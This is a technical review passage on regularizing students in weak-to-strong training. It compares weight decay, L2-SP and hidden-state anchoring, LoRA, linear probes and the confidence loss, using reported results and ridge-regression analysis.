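The last term multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, that factor is 0.999999, so 10,000 steps of decay shrink the weights by about 1%. Many runs are much shorter. Burns and colleagues trained on their language tasks for two epochs in batches of 32, so 20,000 weak labels would give 1,250 steps. At the same learning rate and decay, the weights would shrink by about 0.1%.

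Weight decay this weak can't filter out the teacher's errors, because it removes at most 1% of the changes the student learns during fine-tuning. Removing half of what the student learned at the start of the run would take a weight decay of about 7, which would also halve the pretrained weights.

Pretraining uses much higher learning rates and many more steps than fine-tuning. In a hypothetical run with a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, decay alone would leave only 5% of the initial weights. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger decay during pretraining steadily narrowed the gap between training and validation loss in 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. We can't expect the same effect from a short fine-tuning run with the same decay setting. The product of learning rate and decay is a better guide than the decay setting alone,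 and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier advice to keep that product constant when tuning the two.

AdamW's decay also differs from adding an L2 (ridge) penalty to the loss. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) explains that an L2 penalty adds λθ to the gradient, and Adam then divides the whole gradient by √v. Weights with large past gradients therefore get less regularization. If two weights are the same size but one has gradients 100 times larger, the L2 penalty shrinks that one 100 times more slowly. AdamW applies the decay separately, so both shrink at the same rate.

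The two methods would also converge to different solutions. In a linear model with squared loss, Adam with an L2 term would settle at the ridge solution. AdamW would settle roughly where each weight's gradient balances λ√v θ, which amounts to a different ridge penalty for each weight.

Stronger weight decay is still not a useful penalty for a pretrained student. In the earlier example, where the student had already learned a slow pattern that its teacher lacked, a penalty towards zero erases that pattern by the time training converges. The error is then at least 0.36, compared with about 0.008 for a penalty towards the pretrained predictor.

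### An early test that found no benefit

Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout to stop their students from imitating the weak labels, and found no significant improvement. They call these experiments preliminary and say better tuning might change the result. They don't report which strengths they tried. If the learning rate and number of steps were similar to those above, even ten times the usual decay would have changed the weights very little.

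Burns and colleagues suggest that regularization could matter more where the student can fit the weak labels well, since their own students tended to imitate them poorly. They built such a case with linear classifiers, giving the teacher only some of the student's features so that the student could copy it exactly. The students overfit to the teacher's errors and gained little, despite a light ridge penalty. They used only the software's default penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment what a stronger one would have done.

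A penalty on the student's predictions worked better. Burns and colleagues trained the student on a mixture of the weak label and its own prediction, rounded to yes or no, with a weight of up to 0.5 on the prediction, or 0.75 for the largest students. When the gap between the weak and strong models was large, choosing the stopping point with weak labels instead of true ones lost about 5 points of PGR with this confidence loss, compared with 15 without it. Regularization can therefore make the stopping point less critical, although weight decay did not show this.

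There appears to be no later weak-to-strong experiment that varies ordinary weight decay in full fine-tuning.

### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

The simplest anchoring penalty, known as L2-SP, replaces the distance from zero with the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀:

loss on the weak labels + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

This is a ridge penalty on the change in weights, δ = θ − θ₀. If the change is small, the student's output is approximately linear in it:

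f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·δ

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, measured at the pretrained weights. With squared loss, training then minimizes the average of

(φ(x)·δ − [y(x) − f(x; θ₀)])²

plus λ‖δ‖², where y(x) is the weak label. That is ordinary ridge regression, with δ as the weights and the difference between the weak label and the pretrained output as the target. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the student moves a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way from its pretrained output to the teacher's. It follows the teacher in fast directions and keeps its own answer in slow ones. Moniri and Hassani's weighted ridge instead makes a pretrained direction cheap to use, without preserving what the student already predicts along it.

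Hu, Li and Yu (2019) prove in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* that training the linearized model with this penalty converges to the ridge solution. The linear approximation is accurate for very wide networks, whose weights change little during training. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularization Matters* that this kind of analysis fails with a standard L2 penalty on the weights themselves. They construct a task with d input dimensions that a network with an L2 penalty can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, while the linearized model needs at least on the order of d². A penalty towards zero can therefore be valuable when a network learns its features from scratch, but the ridge theory doesn't describe the penalty's effect in that case.

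An anchoring penalty can be made much stronger than weight decay without destroying the pretrained weights. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) gives a version that, like AdamW's decay, is separate from the gradient step. After each step, it moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way back to θ₀. With λ = 0.1 and the learning rate used above, this penalty is as weak as weight decay. With λ = 100, ordinary weight decay would wipe out the pretrained weights, but the anchoring penalty would only limit how far they move. A weight that the gradient pushed steadily in one direction for 10,000 steps would move about a tenth as far as it would without the penalty.

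Holding the student close does not guarantee a benefit, however. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on true labels for clip art and tested it on clip art and four other styles of image. They varied the strength of L2-SP:

| λ | Distance moved | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 41.3% |
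| 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |

Weak penalties had almost no effect, and strong ones kept the model from learning the task. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the penalty pulling equally on every layer. Their alternative pulls a layer back only when the current gradient opposes the direction in which that layer has moved. At its strongest setting, this method reached 81.2% on clip art and 45.7% on the other styles.

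That rule could work less well with weak labels, because it treats a steady fall in the training loss as a sign of useful learning. A layer that steadily learns the teacher's systematic mistakes also lowers that loss, so the rule would not constrain it.

### Anchoring when the labels are wrong

Hu and colleagues tested their penalty on image classification with randomly corrupted labels. A two-layer network learned to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, and an 11-layer network learned to tell airplanes from cars. In both cases, test error with the penalty was similar to that of early stopping and lower than that of full training without a penalty. With the penalty, validation accuracy kept rising almost throughout training, so the stopping point mattered much less.

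They also tried a method equivalent to the distance penalty in the linearized model. It gives every training example an adjustable number that can absorb part of its label, and discards these numbers after training. On ten classes of small photographs with 40% of the labels wrong, a deeper network reached 87.8% accuracy at the end of training with this method, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training stopped at the best validation epoch. The linear approximation probably doesn't hold for this network, so the theorem can't explain the result.

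Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, started from pretrained models, which is closer to the weak-to-strong setting. They compared early stopping, weight decay and L2-SP on seven image datasets with true labels. Average accuracy was 81.9% with early stopping, 82.4% with weight decay and 84.1% with L2-SP. The largest gain from L2-SP was 6 points on a dataset of dog breeds, many of which also appear in the ImageNet photographs used for pretraining.

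Li and Zhang found that fine-tuning moves the upper layers of a network much further than the lower ones. They therefore set a separate limit for each layer i:

‖W_i − W_i⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ D γ^(i−1), with γ > 1

W_i⁽⁰⁾ is the layer's pretrained weight matrix, D is the limit for the first layer, and γ sets how quickly the limits grow. If a training step takes a layer's weights past their limit, the method moves them back to the boundary. Li and Zhang also correct labels when the network confidently predicts a different one, and they give less weight to examples with a high loss.

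They tested the methods on photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, using random label errors and errors made by another network. The second kind resembles a weak teacher's mistakes:

| Wrong training labels | Early stopping | Same distance limit for every layer | Layer-wise limits with label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 65.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| 40%, random | 57.5% | 62.7% | 68.1% |
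| 60%, random | 44.6% | 51.2% | 57.6% |
| 25%, from another network | 67.5% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

The uniform limit improved on early stopping by 4.4 points with 20% random errors, but by only 1.4 points with a similar share of errors from another network. This fits the distinction between memorization and imitation. Memorizing isolated errors may require large weight changes, which a distance limit prevents, while a smaller change may be enough to imitate another network's consistent rule.

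The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers one dataset and label errors from one network. The students were also less accurate on test images than the labels they had trained on, so this wasn't weak-to-strong generalization. The settings came from a search on validation data, whose labels were not corrupted as the training labels were.

### Anchoring the hidden states

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, anchor the student's hidden states, the activations that pass from one layer to the next, instead of its weights. They call the method ANCHOR and apply it to reward models that give each reply its own score. During training, both the student and a frozen copy of the pretrained model process each pair of replies. The loss for a pair is

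−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λ(D_a + D_b)

where q is the probability the teacher gives to the first reply being better, and p is the student's probability. D_a and D_b measure how far the student's final-layer hidden states have drifted from the frozen copy's on each reply, as a mean squared difference over the reply's tokens and the dimensions of the hidden state. The frozen copy is needed only during training. In one measured run, it added 14% to the training time and almost nothing to peak memory use.

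The penalty does not apply to the reward head, the last linear layer, which turns hidden states into a score. The student would approach a linear probe on a frozen model if λ were very large, and it is an ordinary fine-tuned student when λ = 0. For values in between, the student can use anything its pretrained hidden states already contain and is penalized only for changing them.

Le and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama to teach an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to teach an 8-billion-parameter one. They trained every model with LoRA for three epochs. Three datasets covered helpfulness and three covered harmlessness. Each student trained on weak labels from one dataset and was then tested on all three in that category. The datasets within a category differ in their prompts, reply styles and rules for choosing the better reply.

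They tried λ values of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on one Llama setting and used the value with the best validation performance, 0.0001, in all the other experiments. This was the weakest penalty they tried, so an even weaker one might have done better. It was also best or tied for best in two Qwen settings, which is some evidence that a value chosen on one model can work on another. The student whose hidden states stayed closest to the pretrained model's did not perform best.

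Across the 12 combinations of model family and training dataset, ordinary students beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the dataset they trained on, and anchored students did so by about 2.3. On the other datasets, anchoring raised the average gain from 2.4 to about 3.4 points. It also raised a Llama student's accuracy at choosing the best of four replies on UltraFeedback, one of the helpfulness datasets, by an average of 2.2 points.

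These gains come from small weak-strong gaps. The ceiling models beat the teachers by only 2.2 points on average. In one Qwen setting the gap was 0.08 points, so the anchored student's gain of 2.2 points gives a PGR of about 2,700%. The experiments therefore don't show how anchoring performs with the large gaps where Burns and colleagues found the most overtraining.

Anchoring also failed in some cases. The anchored Qwen student scored 2.6 points below its teacher when it was trained on HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The ordinary student almost matched the teacher in the same test. Changing the penalty strength or anchoring the middle layers didn't fix this. On average, students trained on true labels from a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower than models trained on true labels from the test dataset. Using weak labels widened this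 gap by 1.2 points for ordinary students and 0.2 points for anchored ones. So most of the remaining loss comes from differences between datasets, which anchoring can't remove.

### Anchoring against early stopping

Le and colleagues also compared ANCHOR with early stopping and L2-SP, using students trained on HelpSteer3. Another control, weight interpolation, trains the student in the usual way and then scales down the change in its weights. The table gives each student's gain over its teacher in percentage points, first on HelpSteer3 and then on Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback:

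| Method | Llama: HelpSteer3 | Llama: Anthropic | Llama: UltraFeedback | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: Anthropic | Qwen: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 | −3.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | −3.8 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Keeping 75% of the weight change | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.0001 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 | – | – | – |
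| ANCHOR, λ = 0.0001 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 0.3 | −2.6 | 4.7 |

ANCHOR did better than early stopping in all six comparisons, and L2-SP did so in the three where Le and colleagues tested it. Some of the differences are very small. With Llama on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR's 1.1-point advantage amounts to about ten of the 915 test pairs. Its 4.4-point advantage on Anthropic's data, about 100 of 2,332 pairs, is less likely to be due to chance. The comparison also favors ANCHOR somewhat, because Le and colleagues chose its λ in this same Llama setting.

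Early stopping used validation data from the training dataset, so these results apply to one stopping rule, not to the best possible stopping point. With Qwen, the rule did worse than training to the end. An oracle that picked the best-scoring checkpoint, with the last one included, could not have done worse than the last on the data it used to choose.

L2-SP was not very sensitive to λ. As λ varied from 0.00001 to 0.001, the Llama student's gain on HelpSteer3 stayed between 2.3 and 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 points for full training. All three ANCHOR strengths also beat full training there, with gains from 2.6 to 3.6 points. For this student and dataset, a penalty strength that was off by a factor of ten would still have preserved more of the gain than no penalty.

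Shrinking the weight change after training was much riskier. When Le and colleagues halved it, the Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 75.7% to about 57%, not far above guessing. In a linear model whose output starts near zero, halving the change would halve every score and leave every preference the same. The drop suggests that the linear approximation behind the ridge analysis describes these students poorly, even though penalties during training helped them.

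## Low-rank updates and linear probes

An anchoring penalty discourages changes to the student's weights without ruling any out. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and linear probes restrict which changes are possible but don't penalize the ones they allow, so a student trained with either method can still be overtrained.

### What a low-rank update can change

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For an input x, the layer then computes

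(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank is 8. A reduces the 4,096 input values to 8, and B expands those 8 values back to 4,096. Each thin matrix has 8 × 4,096 entries, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) explains that most implementations start one thin matrix at random values and the other at zero. BA is then zero, so the student starts out identical to the pretrained model.

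The rank limits how many directions the change can use, but not how large it can be. Multiplying B by 100 makes the change 100 times larger and leaves its rank at 8. The size of the change affects what the student keeps from pretraining. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analyze a simplified model of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different words. Their analysis suggests that forgetting begins abruptly once a low-rank update is large enough.

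The linear theory has no counterpart to LoRA. A linear student with one output has a single row of weights, and any change to that row has rank 1, so LoRA permits every change that full training does. LoRA's effect on a language model must come from matrices with many outputs, and we can't describe it as a fraction copied in each eigendirection.

A low-rank update can keep a student from memorizing its labels if the training set is large enough. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) argues that a rank-r update to a d × k matrix cannot fit every possible labeling of n examples once n exceeds r(d + k − r). For the matrix above, this threshold is 65,472. Weak-to-strong training sets are often smaller, and engineers usually adapt many matrices at once, so the limit will rarely apply. It also concerns arbitrary labels, whereas a weak teacher's labels follow a rule that a smaller model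 could compute, and the student may need only a few directions to imitate that rule.

Steele tested the idea by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic with some labels flipped at random. The LoRA ranks ranged from 2 to 64. After 50 epochs without early stopping, ranks 2 and 4 could not fit all the labels at the higher error rates, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to fitting all of them even when 40% were wrong. At rank 8, the loss on correct labels fell before the loss on wrong ones, and higher ranks shortened the delay. LoRA students therefore still benefit from early stopping, at least when they have enough capacity to memorize.

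The best rank in these tests was about 8 when 30% of the labels were wrong. Steele also derives how the best rank should depend on the error rate η. It is proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2a + 1))

where a measures how quickly a higher rank improves the approximation to the truth. With a = 1, going from no wrong labels to 40% wrong labels lowers the best rank by only about 11%. By this formula, a rank that suits clean labels is nearly right for noisy ones. But both the formula and the experiments concern random errors, and Steele did not run full fine-tuning for comparison.

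### Weight decay on the two thin matrices

In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the student's weights towards zero. In LoRA, the optimizer trains and decays only A and B. As they shrink, BA shrinks too, so weight decay acts as an anchoring penalty that pulls the layer back towards its pretrained weights W.

For a given update BA, the smallest possible value of this penalty is proportional to the sum of the update's singular values, while L2-SP adds up their squares. Any change to a matrix splits into independent parts, each linking one input direction to one output direction, and the singular value is the size of a part. LoRA produces a part of size s from a row of A with length a and a column of B with length b, where ab = s. A ridge penalty on both is a² + b², which is smallest when a and b both equal √s, giving 2s. Over all the parts, the smallest penalty is therefore twice the nuclear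 norm of BA, which is the sum of its singular values.

A nuclear norm penalty can remove small changes completely, while a squared penalty only scales them down. Suppose fitting the weak labels alone would give one component of the update size m, and choosing size s instead adds ½(s − m)² to the loss. With a nuclear norm penalty of λs, the best size is m − λ, or zero if m is smaller than λ. With a squared penalty of ½λs², it is m/(1 + λ).

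| Size favored by the weak labels | Nuclear norm, λ = 0.1 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

Decay on A and B would therefore work well if the task required a few large changes and the teacher's errors required many small ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether weak labels have this structure. AdamW only approximates the penalty, because it applies decay separately from the gradient.

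At ordinary settings, the effect of weight decay is negligible. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their chess students at rank 16 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01. One epoch on 50,000 puzzles in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, over which decay shrinks A and B by at most 0.04% each and their product by less than 0.1%. An engineer could make the decay thousands of times stronger without damaging the pretrained weights, which is impossible in full fine-tuning. No weak-to-strong experiment seems to do this.

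*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA improved performance on the new task but substantially reduced it on the model's earlier ones. A penalty on weight changes, scaled by their estimated importance to the earlier tasks, prevented about 4 percentage points of that loss. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model learned the new task less well or more slowly.

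### Learning less and forgetting less

A student's advantage over its teacher comes from pretraining, so a method that preserves more of what the student knew should help it keep the weak-to-strong gain. Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using programming and mathematics data. They did not use labels from a weak teacher.

In programming, models learned more at higher ranks. After four epochs on question-and-answer data, they solved 36% of test problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning also reached 50%, after eight epochs, but it did more damage to other abilities. Average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science fell to 41% with full fine-tuning, compared with 51% at rank 64.

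On programming, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and still caused less forgetting. Full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, each at two strengths, caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning without regularization. In mathematics, LoRA's advantage nearly disappeared, with accuracy on the same three tests after 16 epochs at 57% for rank 256 and 56% for full fine-tuning.

When Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model on large amounts of raw code, the changes to its weight matrices had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically allows. They point out that a low-rank solution might still exist, even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it.

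Learning less could help a weak-to-strong student if what it failed to learn was mostly the teacher's errors. These experiments can't show that, because their training data was of good quality. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so the reduced forgetting isn't simply a result of learning less. At large learning rates, though, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones, so a low rank alone does not guarantee that the student keeps its abilities.

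The learning rate also complicates comparisons of accuracy between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, and Biderman and colleagues found that it needs a rate about ten times higher. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs of each. LoRA was about 2 points less accurate before the learning rates were tuned. Afterwards, it scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning scored 84.1%, which is effectively a tie.

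A swing of more than 2 points is larger than many weak-to-strong gains. In Le and colleagues' experiments, for example, ordinary students beat their teachers by an average of only 1.2 points on the dataset they trained on. Using one learning rate for both methods could therefore easily make the wrong method look better. Tuning each rate properly requires true labels, which brings back the problem of validating on weak labels.

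### LoRA students trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues tried using LoRA to stop students from imitating the weak labels and found no improvement, even when they varied the rank. They don't report varying the learning rate. As with their null result for weight decay, they had not tuned the method fully and give no figures.

They also tried training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning all the layers. The idea is that an untrained classifier causes large, poorly directed updates to the pretrained layers, and that training it first would avoid this. This did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning either.

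Many later experiments use LoRA by default. Le and colleagues trained every model at rank 16, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the same rank for their multiple-choice and chess students. Both studies held the training method constant to compare something else, so neither measured how much of the gain depended on LoRA.

The EleutherAI study has the same limitation. EleutherAI trained its students at rank 8 for up to three epochs, stopped them early using weak validation labels, and by default used the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. The positive PGR on 21 datasets therefore came from students with up to three kinds of regularization. EleutherAI ran a control only for the confidence loss, which did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

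EleutherAI also tried to limit overtraining by changing the labels. After training a student, they used it to relabel the training data and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels. Even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it would fall only to the first student's level, not the teacher's. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

In a small comparison, Le and colleagues trained their Llama student on HelpSteer3 at rank 8 as well as rank 16. The lower rank reduced the student's gain over its teacher on that dataset from 1.7 to 1.5 points, but raised it from 1.5 to 2.9 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and from 4.8 to 6.1 on UltraFeedback. This fits the pattern of learning less and forgetting less.

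Early stopping at rank 16 did better than rank 8 on all three datasets, but its lead on HelpSteer3 was only nine test pairs, and the two almost tied on UltraFeedback. L2-SP beat rank 8 by a wider margin. In this one setting, discouraging large weight changes worked better than halving the rank of the update.

### Probes on frozen features

A linear probe is the closest practical case to the theory of early stopping and ridge regression. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a yes-or-no question and a model with 4,096 activations per layer, training adjusts 4,096 weights and a constant. The activations don't change during training, so we only need to compute their eigendirections once. The main differences from the theory are that probes usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and on a limited number of labels.

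Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments with probes instead of fine-tuned models as both teacher and student. They trained each probe for up to 200 epochs with Adam and no weight decay, and used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training the students. The students beat their teachers much as they had with full fine-tuning, though fine-tuning gave better results overall. The weak-to-strong gain therefore does not require changing the model's features or adding an explicit penalty. Awano and Suzuki suggest this may be why so much of the early theory assumes fixed features.

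Probes also work on features that a model learned without labels. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label photographs for training probes on two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy. With true labels they would have reached 63.7% and 74.9%, so the PGRs were 58% and 42%.

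Freezing the features does not stop a probe from copying errors that those features can express. This explains the poor results, described earlier, when Burns and colleagues gave a linear teacher some of its student's features. They ran two variations on the same science questions:

- When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
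- When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, the student recovered to roughly that teacher's original accuracy. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

A linear probe on a frozen student is therefore least likely to reproduce the teacher's mistakes when the student's features make the correct labels easy to predict and the mistakes hard to predict. Pretraining determines those features, and the engineer can only choose which layer to probe.

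### A ridge penalty on a language model's features

EleutherAI tested the ridge penalty in almost the form the theory describes. It trained logistic regression, a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, on the activations of Llama 3's middle layer, with the same weak labels it used for the LoRA students. It also tested a nearest-neighbor probe, which labels an example by averaging the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Using more neighbors regularizes this probe more strongly, as a larger penalty does for logistic regression.

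Both probes occasionally beat the ordinary LoRA students but did worse overall, with poor results on many datasets and extremely low PGR in some cases. Varying the penalty for logistic regression did not solve the problem, though a value of about 0.01 was best "when it works at all". On most datasets, results got steadily worse as the number of neighbors rose above 50, though on a few they improved. Middle layers seemed slightly better than early or late ones.

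The best penalty was between the extremes, as ridge theory predicts, but even with that penalty many probes did worse than the LoRA students. The tuning method can't explain this, because it favored the probes. EleutherAI compared probe settings by their accuracy against true labels, while early stopping for the LoRA students relied only on weak labels. More likely, the frozen features at a single layer didn't contain enough of the answer in a form that a linear classifier could use.

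The probes were no more useful for cleaning the training data. In one test, EleutherAI removed the 10% of weak labels that differed most from the probe's predictions and trained a LoRA student on the rest. In another, EleutherAI replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both methods performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

### What freezing the features costs

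Burns and colleagues measured how much freezing the model lowers accuracy, even with perfect supervision. On a subset of their language datasets, probes trained on true labels averaged 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. No stopping time or ridge penalty can recover those 10 points, because the final layer's features don't represent the tasks fully linearly.

How much this matters depends on the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher scored 70% on tasks with these averages, a probe that avoided all the teacher's errors would reach 72%. A fully fine-tuned student, with a ceiling of 82%, would match the probe by recovering 17% of the gap between the teacher and that ceiling, which is less than most students recovered on the language datasets. If the teacher scored 60%, the fine-tuned student would have to recover 55% of the gap to match the same probe. Freezing the features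 is therefore more promising when the teacher is less accurate, provided the probe avoids most of the teacher's errors.

Fine-tuning on weak labels can also improve the strong model's features. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, froze it, and then trained a probe on its activations with true labels. The probe averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%, and was clearly more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Fine-tuning had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though its output still repeated some of the teacher's errors.

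Part of the damage from weak labels may therefore lie in the final step from features to answers, where a few true labels could repair it. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels, then applying weak-to-strong methods to a probe on the improved features. Their 78% came from a probe trained on true labels, so it doesn't show how well this proposal would work with a probe trained only on weak labels.

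## What changes as the student and the gap grow

The gap between a teacher and a student can widen because the student has more features, because pretraining has fitted those features better to the task, or because the teacher is worse. Large projects also tend to use more weak labels, since a small model can produce them with little compute. These changes affect the best stopping time and the best penalty differently, but experiments on language models rarely separate them. A larger model in the GPT-4 family has both more weights and better pretraining than a smaller one, so a trend across student sizes could come from either.

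### Larger students copy less and lose more

Burns and colleagues measured how often their students gave the same answers as their teachers on test questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. But agreement fell as students grew, on language tasks, chess and reward modeling. On language tasks, the trend was especially strong for questions the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has trouble fitting another model's errors from a limited amount of fine-tuning data, even though larger students have more capacity to imitate.

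This is consistent with the finding that overtraining does the most damage when the gap is large, because a student can lose more accuracy to overtraining and still copy fewer of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A small student peaks at 63 during training and finishes at 62, sharing 36 of the teacher's 40 mistakes. A large student peaks at 72 and finishes at 68, sharing 29 of them. The large student loses four times as much accuracy to overtraining but copies seven fewer mistakes.

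For a given teacher, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell with student size on chess. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because students of the smallest chess teachers had nearly the same accuracy whatever their size. For example, if a teacher scores 30% and its students always score 34%, PGR is 20% when the ceiling is 50% but only 10% when a larger student's ceiling is 70%.

The training recipes also differed. The chess students trained for five epochs (about 7,800 steps) on 50,000 puzzles, with no early stopping. The language-task students trained for at most two epochs and could stop earlier, so the chess students had more opportunity to overtrain. The plots of accuracy during training cover only reward modeling and language tasks, so they can't show how much this mattered for chess.

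Some of the large chess students with much weaker teachers performed worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. A penalty that keeps the student close to its pretrained predictions is designed to prevent this kind of decline, but Burns and colleagues did not try one on chess.

Bootstrapping reduces the gap between teacher and student. The teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one, until the final student learns from a model not much smaller than itself. With two intermediate models, PGR on chess improved, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy now kept rising with size. Preliminary tests showed only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modeling, where a large gap had not lowered PGR even without bootstrapping.

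### The confidence loss

The explicit regularizer with the best results at large gaps acts on the student's predictions, not its weights. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the teacher's probability of yes and f the student's. Let h be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The confidence loss is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy(f, w) + α × cross-entropy(f, h)

This is the same as ordinary training on the mixed label (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2 and so towards no. With α = 0.5 the mixed label is 0.6, and with α = 0.75 it is 0.8, so in both cases the student can keep answering yes. The mixed label stays above one half whenever

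α > (0.5 − w) / (1 − w)

For w = 0.2, α has to exceed 0.375. Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, α passes 0.375 a tenth of the way through training. After that, the loss on this question no longer pushes the student to change its answer, although training on other questions still might. The confidence loss resembles early stopping applied separately to each question on which student and teacher disagree.

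With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their teachers less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, they matched the true labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on. The choice of stopping point mattered much less at large gaps.

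Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. This is likely because the loss preserves the student's answers from early in training, and a small student's early answers are less often better than its teacher's. This may also be why EleutherAI found only a small average improvement with an 8-billion-parameter student.

The method also did little on some datasets, even at large gaps. To keep the student from drifting towards one answer, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as yes. This requires knowing how common each answer is, and they consider it practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

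Making imitation harder is not enough by itself. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not make the students more accurate. The confidence loss also gives the student something better to learn from, provided its own early answers are good.

### When a fully trained student still wins

Some students keep their advantage with neither early stopping nor a penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi explain when this happens in linear regression. In their first model, teacher and student have the same p features, and both train to convergence. If the number of weak labels, m, is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly. With fewer labels, it learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs, and it sets the rest to zero.

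On average over random inputs, this student copies a larger fraction of the teacher's signal in directions with larger eigenvalues, and the fractions add up to m, the number of weak labels. In large problems, the fraction for a direction with eigenvalue s is close to the ridge filter s/(s + κ), where κ depends on m. For example, with 400 directions, eigenvalues k^(−1.8) and 20 weak labels, the student copies about 99% of the signal in the first direction, half in the 12th and 2% in the 100th. A shortage of labels therefore acts much like a ridge penalty that the engineer didn't choose.

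In simulations of this case, where the teacher had learned from 200 noisy true labels, the student started to outperform it at about 17 weak labels. When the eigenvalues fell faster, as k^(−2.2), the student needed about 38. The gain disappeared as the number of weak labels approached 400. With four times as much noise and the faster fall, the student outperformed the teacher with one or two labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and then outperformed it again. If all eigenvalues are equal, having few weak labels removes the same proportion of the true signal and the teacher's error, so there is no gain, which is why Moniri and Hassani's overparameterized students needed an explicit penalty.

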